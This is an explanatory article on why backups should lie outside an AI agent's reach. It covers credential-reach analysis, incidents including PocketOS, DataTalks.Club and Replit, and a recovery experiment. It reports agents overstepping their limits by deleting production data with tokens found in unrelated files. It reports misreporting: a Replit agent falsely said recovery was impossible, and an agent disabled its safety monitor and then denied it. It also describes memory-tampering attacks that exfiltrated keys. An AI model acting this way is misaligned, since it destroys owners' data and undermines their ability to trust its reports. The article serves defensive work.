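# Backups an AI agent cannot reach: encrypted off-host exports under human control

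## What it means for a recovery plan to be independent of the agent

A backup is a copy of data that the owner can use to rebuild a system after a loss. Organisations have long kept backups in case of disk failure, fire or accidental deletion, and many now let AI agents work on the systems those backups protect. An agent here means an AI system that acts through tools, such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands) or the control interface of a cloud service, with some freedom to choose its own steps. Those tools let an agent repair a database, but they also let it destroy one. If the agent can destroy the backups too, or if the owner depends on it to restore them, a single fault can destroy the system and prevent its recovery.

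A recovery plan is usually considered independent if the means of recovery lie outside the authority of whatever may have caused the damage. This principle is older than AI agents. System Overlord's *Security 101* (2020), a security blog post, applies it to infected computers, which must be unable to delete, modify or replace their own backups because malware can do anything that a legitimate user or service on the machine can do. Much the same reasoning applies to an agent, since it also acts through permissions granted to a legitimate account.

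### Authority, credentials and distance

Later calculations use an invented firm that runs its business from a 40 GB database. About 2 GB of the data changes each day, and a scheduled job exports the data every night. The firm's developers use a coding agent that has shell access to one of the firm's servers and a token for its cloud account.

The cloud service grants permissions to principals, not to the agent as such. A principal is an identity that the service recognises, such as a user account, a service account (one that belongs to a program) or whoever holds a particular token. A credential, such as a password, a key or the token itself, proves that identity, and anyone who presents it gets the permissions that go with it. The agent's reach therefore extends beyond its task to everything it can affect with the credentials it holds and any others it can find or obtain by using them.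 If a developer left an administrator's key in a settings file on the server, that key is within the agent's reach, even if the developer did not intend the agent to use it.

Snapshots and exports perform very differently under this test. A snapshot is an earlier state of the data that the same storage system keeps beside the live data. Snapshots are quick to make and restore, but they are lost if the system that holds them is lost, as the software company PocketOS found when an agent deleted its live database and the backups together. An export is a copy that the owner can restore without the original system.

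An off-host export is stored on a different machine from the one the agent runs on, but the agent may still be able to reach it. Suppose the example firm sends its exports to a bucket, a named container for files in cloud storage, in another city. A fire in the server room would not damage them. But if the token on the server has permission to delete from the bucket, the agent can empty it with one command.

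MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Backup* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, says backups should be kept off the system and protected from the methods an adversary would use to reach and destroy them. For cloud storage, it recommends copies in other accounts or regions, but these don't protect equally well against an agent. A token with rights across a whole account will often work in every region, so a second region helps against an outage but does little against the token. A second account helps if its credentials are not on the agent's machine and the first account has no control over it. Even this can fail if a higher-level account controls both. System Overlord describes backup servers that belong to the same Windows domain (the central directory of a network's accounts) as everything else, where anyone who takes over the domain administrator's account can move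 on to the backup server.

Checklists may not show whether machines can delete their own backups. Safeguard 11.4 of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures, calls for "an isolated instance of recovery data". To score it under the Controls Assessment Specification's *Establish and Maintain an Isolated Instance of Recovery Data*, an assessor looks up where each machine sends its backups and calculates the percentage with an isolated destination. Unless the assessor reads "isolated" strictly, a firm could get full marks even if every one of those machines holds a key that can delete the copies.

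An action is out-of-band if it goes through a channel, an account and a device that the agent cannot reach. A phone call between the owner and the storage provider normally qualifies, but a confirmation e-mail does not if the agent can read the mailbox.

### From the 3-2-1 rule to attacks on backups

For many years the standard advice was the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for at least three copies of the data (counting the live data), on two kinds of device or medium, with one copy at another site. TrustedSec's *Hardening Backups Against Ransomware* traces the rule's weakness to traditional backup's assumption that any disaster stays within one place. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, can ruin servers on several continents at once if they share a network. Its operators also look for the backups and try to destroy them before encrypting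 the files.

In *Offline backups in an online world*, James L reported in 2019 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen numerous incidents in which ransomware also encrypted the USB and network drives that held the backups. Other incidents had reached backups in cloud storage. The 3-2-1 rule does not require any copy to be offline, so James L gave priority to another rule, that at least one backup should be disconnected at any given time. For cloud storage, disconnection has to mean that client machines hold no valid credentials while the storage is idle, or that the storage refuses their connections. This shifted the advice from where a copy is kept to who can control it. A later variant, 3-2-1-1-0, adds one copy that is offline or immutable (cannot be changed or deleted) and requires a test restore with zero errors.

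*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations by the security firm Mandiant during 2025 and describes a shift among ransomware groups to "recovery denial". The groups targeted backup infrastructure and the systems that manage identities and virtual machines, and deleted backup objects from cloud storage.

How often attackers attack backups is harder to establish than the marketing of backup products implies. In the newest survey, the analyst firm Omdia questioned 700 people in February and March 2026, all at organisations with 1,000 to 9,999 employees. Barnett (2026), in *Cyber Recovery Is Slipping*, reports that 96% of the line-of-business leaders surveyed said that attackers regularly target backups, which measures what managers believe. There were 200 of these leaders, according to Object First (2026), the storage vendor that commissioned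 the survey. A smaller survey, of 500 people by the backup vendor Arcserve Japan in December 2025, asked about actual damage. According to a Japanese news report on it, @IT's *NASでもテープでもない、ランサムウェア時代の「バックアップ保存先」トップは？* (2026), 89% of the companies that had suffered an attack found their backup data encrypted. Only 7% of respondents reported a definite attack in the previous two years, which would make the base about 35 companies. Another common figure, that criminals tried to compromise the backups in 94% of attacks, comes from Sophos research from 2024. Coisne (2026) repeats it without the date in *10 Reasons You Need an Independent, Offsite Backup in 2026*, a post for the backup vendor Plakar.

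Attackers routinely target backups, but many backups survive. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Of the 1,214 whose data was encrypted, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% in the 2025 edition. The security consultancy S-RM drew on more than 800 incidents of all kinds in 2025. According to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (2026), S-RM found that backups were in place in 88% of the ransomware cases and mostly viable in 69%. None of these figures distinguishes backups that attackers couldn't reach from those that survived by luck. Even among victims with fully viable backups, 30% paid the ransom, in a year when attackers stole data in 80% of cases.

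### Five ways to defeat a recovery

The NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, published in November 2024, sets out five requirements for a backup service that must withstand an attacker who already controls the customer's systems. The threats behind these requirements can also be grouped into five by what an actor can do, including one added for agents.

The simplest way for an agent to defeat a recovery plan is to delete the backups. Many services delay permanent deletion, so the provider can still restore data that appears to be gone, but this helps only if the owner notices in time. The NCSC also describes a stricter arrangement. The service refuses destructive requests from every customer account, whether a person or a program uses it, and the owner authorises rare exceptions out-of-band.

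An actor can instead alter the copies or replace good ones with bad, sometimes without breaking into anything. Suppose the example firm's storage keeps the latest fourteen exports. An agent that can start the export job could damage the database and then run the job fourteen times in an afternoon, replacing every good copy with a damaged one. The NCSC therefore advises keeping copies for a fixed period rather than keeping a fixed number of them.

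Copies may also survive intact but be useless because the actor has made them unreadable or locked the owner out. Deleting the encryption key effectively deletes the data, and so does removing every account that can open the backup store. The NCSC suggests keeping a master key on paper in a safe in case a key is lost. It also suggests guarding against lock-out with a separate account or device, or with a passphrase that the customer keeps in physical form and gives by telephone.

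A slower method is to quietly stop new backups from being made. The existing backups stay intact but become less useful as they age; at the example firm, each night without an export adds another 2 GB of changes that no export contains. Backups can also fail without an attacker. Coisne mentions a French hospital that learned, after a ransomware attack, that its server's backup system had never worked. The NCSC lists "backups stopping" among the events that should trigger an alert, and says the alert should arrive even if the customer's own infrastructure is compromised.

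Unlike most ransomware, an AI agent can also give the owner false information about whether recovery is possible, because people routinely ask agents for status reports. If the agent wrongly reports that the backups are sound, the owner may not check them until the good versions have expired. If it wrongly reports that nothing is recoverable, the owner may rebuild by hand or pay somebody, even though a good copy is still in storage. Protecting the storage doesn't prevent either problem, because the copies themselves are untouched. The owner needs a way to check that doesn't rely on the agent, and the surest is a trial restore.

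### Why intent does not matter

Each of the five can happen by accident, through a hijacking or deliberately. The protection is the same in all three cases because it limits what a credential can do, whatever the motive for using it. Self-securing storage, a research design, works the same way: the storage device keeps old versions regardless of what its clients order or why.

Honest mistakes are the most common reason to need a recovery plan. Coisne describes teams that give coding agents cloud keys and a senior engineer's shell access, then let them run without approval for each step. If such an agent wipes a directory to "fix" something, Coisne observes, its owner is in the same position as after an attack. Mistakes can also destroy data when no agent is involved. In 2024 a misconfiguration at Google Cloud deleted the cloud subscription of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, which used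 a backup kept with a different provider to help it recover.

A hijacked agent is one that an outsider steers, for example by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Some evidence suggests that attackers now use victims' AI systems against them. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) covers a poll of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security firm Semperis, in which 44% reported that attackers had exploited their organizations' AI systems. "AI systems" includes much more than agents with shell access, and the figure doesn't address backups, so it supports the possibility of such attacks but doesn't show how common they are.

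The last case is an agent that deliberately does harm without an outsider directing it. People disagree about how likely this is, but a recovery plan based on what the agent is authorized to do doesn't depend on the answer. The owner can start restoring before working out which of the three cases occurred. Recovery would presumably be needed less often with a more reliable model, but that model's token would still permit the same commands.

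A mistaken command usually hits whatever is closest, but a hostile actor will test the boundary harder by searching the machine for other keys, and may wait for old versions to expire. An owner who plans only for mistakes might therefore settle for removing the delete permission from the agent's token. An owner who also plans for hostile actors has to account for everything the agent could obtain from the machine it works on.

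### How much loss, and how long a wait

Keeping recovery away from the agent is less convenient, mainly because a person has to take part. Two standard measures help an owner decide how much inconvenience to accept. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest amount of recent work the owner is prepared to lose, measured as time before the damage. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest acceptable wait until the system works again. Organisations often miss these targets. Object First reports that in the Omdia survey, 76% said their largest data loss had exceeded the RPO, and 64% had experienced an outage longer than the RTO.

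The example firm's export starts at 2 a.m. If the agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the firm loses 15 hours of work, or 1.25 GB of changes at an even pace. The loss is greatest just before the next export finishes. If an export takes an hour and captures the data as it stood at the start, a deletion at 2:59 a.m. loses almost 25 hours of work, or about 2.1 GB. A nightly schedule therefore cannot meet an RPO of 24 hours, and one failed export that nobody notices adds another day to the loss.

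The network is the first limit on the RTO. Downloading 40 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 53 minutes. A target of one hour would leave less than seven minutes to find the person who holds the decryption key, decrypt the export, check it and load it into a new database. A snapshot on the same storage system might restore the data in a few minutes, so the firm has good reason to keep snapshots for ordinary mistakes, as long as it does not count them among the copies that the agent cannot reach.

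## How one agent can destroy both the data and its backups

An owner can work out in advance which backups an agent could destroy. The first step is to list the agent's credentials and the backup copies. The list of credentials is usually longer than expected.

### Working out the reach

To find every credential an agent could get, an operator can list those it holds at the start of a task, then add any others that each one lets it read or obtain. An agent can read keys in settings files, scripts, command histories and password stores. It can obtain others by creating a new token, resetting a password through a mailbox it can open, or editing a script that a scheduled job later runs under a more powerful account. The operator goes through the growing list again until a complete pass adds nothing. It helps to count identities instead of tokens, since an agent that can create tokens could make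 any number of them for the same account.

The next step is to check, for each copy of the data, whether any identity on the list can delete it, alter it or lock the owner out of it. If any of them can, that copy is within reach. This includes indirect means, such as deleting the disk that holds a backup or the key that decrypts it. If nobody knows whether an identity can do these things, it is safest to assume that it can.

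Suppose a developer at the example firm did leave an administrator's key in a settings file on the server. That key opens the cloud service's secret store, which holds the password to a shared mailbox. A second storage company, which holds a weekly copy of the database, sends its password-reset messages to that mailbox. The fourth pass finds nothing new. The firm also keeps a monthly copy on an encrypted drive in a locked drawer, but the drive's passphrase exists only in the secret store.

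| Copy | Can the agent delete it? | Can it alter it? | Can it lock the owner out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots beside the live database | Yes, with the administrator's key | No, the service allows no edits | Yes, by removing the owner's access |
| Nightly exports in the bucket | Yes, with the token it started with | Yes, by overwriting them | Yes, with the administrator's key |
| Weekly copy at the second company | Yes, after a password reset | Yes, by replacing it | Yes, by changing the password |
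| Monthly copy on the drive in the drawer | No | No | Yes, by deleting the passphrase |

The drive appears safe in every column except the last. If the firm kept a paper record of the passphrase in a safe, the drive would give it one copy of the data that the agent could not reach, though that copy could be up to a month old.

The result is a minimum because it covers only what the permissions allow and misses anything an agent might gain by exploiting a software flaw. It also goes out of date whenever someone saves another key on the server.

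### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was hosted on Railway, a cloud platform.

According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, using a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single volumeDelete request, and Railway carried it out without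 asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

The first pass of the reach method leads from the files the agent could read to the token, and the second leads from the token to everything else PocketOS had on Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, confirms that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers. The agent could therefore reach the live volume and also its backups, because Railway's documentation warned, as Crane later pointed out, that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Anyone who had found the token and read that warning could have predicted the loss.

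Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says users could not restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and users can limit a project token to one environment. Third-party apps can also use OAuth, a sign-in method that gives them only the permissions a user has granted. Crane was evidently wrong about environments. But Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token that permits only domain changes, and concedes that the easiest way to use Railway's token page gave more access than the job required. A token limited to staging would presumably have prevented the deletion, but one for managing live domains would have needed access to production and might have permitted the same request.

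Recovery also depended on how the volume was deleted. Railway kept a volume recoverable for 48 hours if it was deleted in the web dashboard, but a volume deleted through the API disappeared at once. If PocketOS had rehearsed an accidental deletion in the dashboard, the recovery would have succeeded without showing that an agent with an API token could delete a volume with no 48-hour recovery period.

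### The copy that only Railway could restore

The newest backup that Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it and began rebuilding later bookings from payment records and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover the rest. At this stage, Jacobs (2026) wrote in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the platform had "no independent backup tier".

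Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" against events such as the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab does not say that PocketOS's data came from these, though that is the natural reading. Crane had believed that PocketOS's backups were lost, but Abdelwahab writes that the request had triggered a cascading deletion, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. For three days, Crane could not tell whether they had been destroyed or were only unavailable.

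Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and now delays deleting the backups too. Railway's *Changelog #0288* describes the old behaviour as immediate removal with "no recovery path". This seems to conflict with the recovery of PocketOS's data, unless the phrase refers only to what customers could do themselves.

Another customer had used the same request eleven days before PocketOS's agent did. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a user with two conflicting volumes reported deleting the wrong one, which held production data, and asked whether Railway had even a low-level snapshot. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. The thread later closed automatically, with no record of a restore. Railway may have had no usable copy of that volume, or the employee may not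 have known to look for one. Crane, by contrast, publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but neither account shows whether that made the difference.

*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad, 2026) describes how a third customer lost a group of tables to a command run inside the database. After the PocketOS recovery, the customer cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for a check of the disaster backups. Forum accounts with no staff label replied that the safeguards that had helped PocketOS did not apply, because the volume was intact and the command was a valid user action. An off-site copy of the volume from the previous day would presumably have contained the missing tables, which suggests that the distinction concerns what Railway commits to restoring. The customer accepted this answer and tried to reconstruct the data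 from the database's own log.

Neither customer blamed an agent, but an agent could cause both losses. It could drop the tables without a cloud token, using only the database password that a coding agent often has for its ordinary work.

A provider's private copy may make it possible to restore a customer's data, as it did here, but the customer cannot count it as part of a recovery plan. The customer cannot inspect the copy, test it or choose its date, and has no promise that the provider will attempt a restore or when it will happen.

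### Backups that share the fate of the original

The agent at PocketOS had to find a token first, but the one at DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses, already had all the access it needed. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the operator Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes how the coding agent Claude Code destroyed the course platform on 26 February 2026, along with two and a half years of students' submissions.

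The cause was a state file used by Terraform, the program with which Grigorev managed the platform. Terraform creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Its state file lists the resources it is responsible for, and its destroy command removes everything on that list. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and started to create duplicates. Grigorev interrupted it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates, then fetched the old files from the other machine. Without Grigorev noticing, the agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. The agent then proposed terraform destroy as a cleaner way to finish the job, and Grigorev let it run.

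The command removed the database, the network and the servers. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, deleted the automated snapshots together with the database. The AWS console still listed a backup made at 2 a.m., but the entry did not open a backup. Grigorev bought a higher level of support, which added about 10% to the bill. AWS staff then found a snapshot that, here too, the customer could neither see nor restore alone. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

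Tom's Hardware, in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, put much of the blame on the wide permissions Grigorev had granted. Grigorev also accepted the blame, and now keeps some backups in separate storage that Terraform does not manage. Each night an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that it works. The separate copies would not be deleted along with the database, as the snapshots were, but a cloud login with enough rights could still delete them directly. To guard against that, Grigorev no longer lets the agent run commands.

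The same thing can happen on a single computer. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a September 2026 Reddit post in which a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The post was the only source for the incident and has since disappeared from Reddit. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was clearing out an old test folder that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The deletion followed the junctions into the live files and removed about 55,550 files in all, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

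The developer used Git, which records earlier versions of files, but the history was on the same disk with no copy on a remote server, and the deletion destroyed it too. Git's index survived, so the developer could still list thousands of file names but could not recover the contents. The agent ran under the developer's own account, so every file that account could delete was within the agent's reach. The instruction to leave the working files alone did not change those permissions.

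Claude deleted the 700 GB home directory of another developer, Sebastien Guillemot, while testing a script meant to prevent dangerous deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The test correctly identified the directory as one to protect, but its clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory anyway. Guillemot had no daily backup but was lucky enough to recover most of the data from Git, a package manager and the logs of earlier sessions, none of which had been set up for recovery.

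In the autumn's most widely reported case, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a new season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November 2026 to 2027 because the finished edit had vanished. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent that the production company, Mastiff, had given access to its server, but an agent may not have been involved. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

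TV4's position shifted during the day, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The broadcaster first said it knew nothing of any agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff and not AI. Digital Trends read Lindqvist's comments as leaving some room for AI involvement, and giving an agent too much access is arguably a human factor too.

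The raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the season again. No one disputes that the backup failed, but neither company has explained how. It might have stopped running months earlier, or it might have worked until the same deletion erased it. A test restore would have revealed the first problem, and a copy that the deletion couldn't reach would have solved the second.

### What the agent reports about the damage

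An agent that deletes data can also be wrong about what is left. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service that writes software from plain-language requests, when its agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Lemkin asked the agent what was left and got the wrong answer. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

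The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack (2025) quoted a description of the rollback function that explicitly included database changes, so the correct answer was available. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, but the account of the exchange about recovery comes from Lemkin's posts. Lemkin suspected that the agent either had invented its answer or did not know what the platform could do.

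Even an honest agent can report only on what it can observe. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the copies that saved the data were in places that even the customer could not see. An agent that had carefully checked every visible backup would have wrongly reported that none remained. The more a backup is separated from the agent's permissions, the less reliable the agent's statements about it are. An owner could let the agent list the exports without letting it change them, but a list of files does not show that any of them can be restored.

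Explanations of the cause deserve similar caution. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane published this answer and treated it as a confession. It may be accurate, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question that assumed fault, and the log of its commands is better evidence of what it did.

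Agents do sometimes report damage promptly and correctly. In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. But a false report can look just like a true one, and newer models are not reliably more honest in their reports. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reported that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after finding the model less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken. In October, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor during a coding task and then "falsely claimed to the user" that it had not, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

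An owner can still use an agent's report as a lead. If the agent reports that something has gone wrong, the owner has good reason to look immediately, and should keep looking even if the agent reports that nothing can be recovered. The owner should ask the provider the same hour, from a personal login, whether the data can be recovered, since any grace period is already running.

### How often this happens

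These cases show that each kind of failure is possible and how it happened, but they provide almost no evidence of how common such failures are. Most became known because the victim wrote a vivid post that spread. Firms that quickly restored their databases from a good export had little reason to post, and firms that lost everything may have preferred to keep quiet.

*Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (yurukusa, 2026) found three reports on the product's official issue tracker between 25 April and 8 May 2026, all from users whose unsaved changes Claude Code had destroyed with Git commands. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, covers 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker. This count is hard to use as a measure of risk, partly because Cyera sells products for controlling such agents, but mainly because nobody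 knows how many agents were at work. The 188 cases would amount to one in 1,000 if there were 188,000 deployments, but one in 100,000 if there were 18.8 million.

For the same reason, the cases cannot be used to rank products. Claude models appear in several of them, but that may reflect how many developers use Claude for this kind of work. The cases also do not show how often an out-of-reach export would have saved the data, because none of the victims is known to have had a recent one, and people who did have one would rarely have made the news.

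## An experiment on backups inside and outside the agent's account

The incidents show that a copy within an agent's reach can disappear with the original, but nobody can rerun the PocketOS deletion with the backups under a different account. In 2026, a research team made this comparison directly in a small experiment with two backup stores, only one of which belonged to an AI agent's account. The team corrupted the agent's own files, in some trials destroyed whatever backups the agent could reach, and then tried to restore the files.

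### The files that shape what an agent does

Agent state is the stored memory, instructions, schedules and settings that shape what an agent does next. It is separate from the language model, which does not change when the agent makes a note. The experiment used the file layout of OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. MEMORY.md holds long-term memory, and a folder of shorter notes covers particular events and topics. Five more files describe the agent's character, its owner, its tools and the rules it works under. The rest of the state is runtime settings, automated tasks and credentials.

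OpenClaw loads its memory and instructions at the start of every session, and the agent rewrites them as it learns. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do by altering them on a live installation connected to real e-mail and payment services. In one attack, they added a web address to the owner's profile and labelled it as the owner's backup location. When later asked to sync its settings to the backup location, the agent uploaded the owner's access keys to the attacker's address. Across four models, tampering with the memory or instructions raised the average success rate of attacks from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%, depending on which part they changed.

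Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* that agents of this type reload memory and settings as authoritative at every start, without checking for tampering. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found the same weakness in saved conversations, where a forged entry reaches the model as if the user had typed it. Restarting a hijacked agent therefore does not fix it, because the altered files load again until someone repairs or replaces them.

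### The recovery test

The recovery experiment assumed that the hijacking had already succeeded. The attacker acted through the agent's own Linux account, with all of its permissions, but could not take over the defences or the kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces permissions. It is reasonable to plan for this situation, because Niu and colleagues found overall attack success rates of 20% to 70% when they ran 406 adversarial tasks on three agent platforms with five models.

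Each recovery trial began with files left by an ordinary session. The researchers copied these files to a backup store, made one legitimate change to the live files, corrupted them and ordered a restore. They varied who controlled the store and whether the attack also destroyed every backup the agent's account could reach. They then compared the restored files with the originals byte by byte and ran a separate health check.

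| Who controls the backup store | Attack corrupts the agent's files | Attack also destroys reachable backups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Restored | Not restored, no backup left |
| A protected account | Restored | Restored |

If the researchers had tested only ordinary corruption, the two stores would have looked equally good. An owner who rehearses a restore without first trying to delete the backups from the agent's account could likewise wrongly conclude that the backups are safe.

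The team then ran eight more attacks against agents with protected backups, targeting different parts of the agent's state with different kinds of damage. All eight restores recovered the files byte for byte, and the restored agents worked.

The experiment produced only twelve results, but repeating the same trials would add little, because Linux refuses a deletion every time the account lacks permission to delete the file. The result was also predictable from the permissions alone. The small number of cases leaves open whether an attacker could find another route to the protected store.

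### What a restore throws away

Every successful restore in the four-way comparison also erased the one legitimate change that the researchers had put in each trial. To better estimate how much a restore would erase in normal use, they counted how many state objects (single files, or groups such as the folder of notes) the agent changed in 236 ordinary sessions. The median was one and the maximum was three. In 86 sessions the agent changed nothing.

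The number of objects changed per session varied widely with the kind of work. Coding sessions averaged 0.15, general assistance 0.74 and knowledge work 0.83. Operations sessions, which included tasks where the agent configured itself, averaged 2.09.

These averages do not show how much an owner would lose by restoring a week-old backup. Ten operations sessions would make about 21 changes at that rate, but the layout has only about ten objects, so many of the changes must be to the same objects. If the agent added a note to MEMORY.md in each of ten sessions, the restore would remove ten notes but count as only one lost object.

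Undoing only the harmful change would avoid this loss, but it is much less dependable. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested 300 cases in which a valid change followed the one to be undone. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time because the test required the later change to survive. A recovery program written for the specific change succeeded in 243 cases when the later change affected a different part of the agent's set-up, but in only 131 of 300 when both changes affected the same part.

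Agents do not reliably repair themselves either. In *MemSecBench* (2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues asked agents to clean up memories that an attacker had poisoned. Across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, 56.1% of the attempts removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept every harmless memory that the test required. This figure is not directly comparable with the perfect score for protected backups in the recovery experiment, because restoring a clean copy removes all the malicious content but would fail Chen and colleagues' test if any required memory was newer than the copy.

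A saved copy also seems to work better than reconstructing the old state. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found that an agent restored from a saved copy behaved like the original, to within one task in 20. When the researchers hid the old instructions and had an optimizer write an undo, the original behaviour did not return. The two results came from different sets of tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An owner can restore the whole copy and then put back later changes that a person has checked, which keeps most of the benefits of both methods.

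### Why blocking and detection did not replace backups

The researchers also tried to prevent the damage by protecting MEMORY.md in five ways, and they tested six methods of altering or removing it. Making the file read-only stopped three of the methods. Giving ownership to the administrator stopped a fourth, in which the agent restored its own permission to write. The agent could still delete the file or move another one into its place, because Linux controls those actions through permissions on the folder.

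Three stronger controls blocked all six methods: a setting that makes a file immutable, and AppArmor and Landlock, two Linux mechanisms that limit what a program may do. All three also blocked a direct update that the operator had approved. They therefore protect an agent's memory from tampering but also prevent the agent from saving anything new to it.

Wang and colleagues found much the same trade-off by a different method. They told the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for its owner's approval. The average success rate of malicious changes fell from 87% to 5%, but the success rate of legitimate changes fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model.

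Detection had a similar problem. The team that ran the recovery experiment also tested AIDE, a program that checks files for changes. AIDE flagged 52 of 55 attacks because they changed files, but it also flagged 32 of 60 normal runs, exactly those in which the agent had updated its own state.

Another detector, STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of requests from programs to the kernel, flagged all 55 attacks but also 58 of the 60 normal runs. A decision tree trained on features such as the size and timing of writes gave only three false alarms, but it could assess just 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those.

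False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one of 1,000 sessions involved an attack and the experiment's rates held, AIDE would probably catch the attack but also raise about 533 false alarms. The decision tree would raise about 50 false alarms but miss nearly three attacks in four. The real rates could be quite different, since the 60 normal runs came from only 20 scenarios, which the researchers chose for contrast.

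A malicious write and a legitimate one can look identical to the operating system. Suppose an agent adds a supplier's new bank details to its memory. The change is legitimate if the owner asked for it and an attack if the instruction came from a forged invoice, but in both cases the same program writes to the same file under the same account. The researchers compared 21 attacks with 21 matching clean runs. In all 42, the system's records identified the altered file and traced the write to the agent. That was useful for an investigation but did not distinguish the attacks from the clean runs.

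Better separation would need information the kernel does not normally have, such as what the owner asked for. The researchers suggest sending all changes to agent state through a trusted program, or allowing them only during a set update phase, but they did not test either idea. Recovery does not require judging every write as it happens, but someone has to choose a copy from before the damage. The experiment always supplied a known good copy.

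### Related tests and the limits of the result

Nobody appears to have repeated the recovery experiment. Tests of recovery are rare. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, counted 452 proposed safeguards, of which two concerned recovery. It also found that 57.9% of the pairings between an attack and a proposed safeguard had never been evaluated.

The most similar test concerns databases and ordinary mistakes. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents routine jobs that contained hazards. With the databases' default settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss. In 215 of them, the agent destroyed only a backup table, which was stored beside the original and which the agent's own login could delete. In 154 of those 215 trials, the instructions told the agent to remove everything missing from a list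 that did not mention the backup. In the other 61, the agent deleted the backup to free disk space. The four models tested were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger models might make such mistakes less often, but the same login would still let them delete the table.

Kaya and colleagues also used scripts, with no AI involved, to make a fixed set of mistakes on four database systems. Without preparation, 68 of the mistakes caused permanent loss, but with a backup made in advance, none did. This shows that the vendors' restore procedures work, but not whether an agent could have reached the backups, because the scripts sent commands only to the databases. On two of the systems, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes was still there after the restore. An attacker could use such an account to get back into an otherwise sound database.

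A separate account also stops protecting a backup once the agent finds that account's password. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in a database table and restricted the agents' own permissions. Agents saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a requested change that their own accounts could not make.

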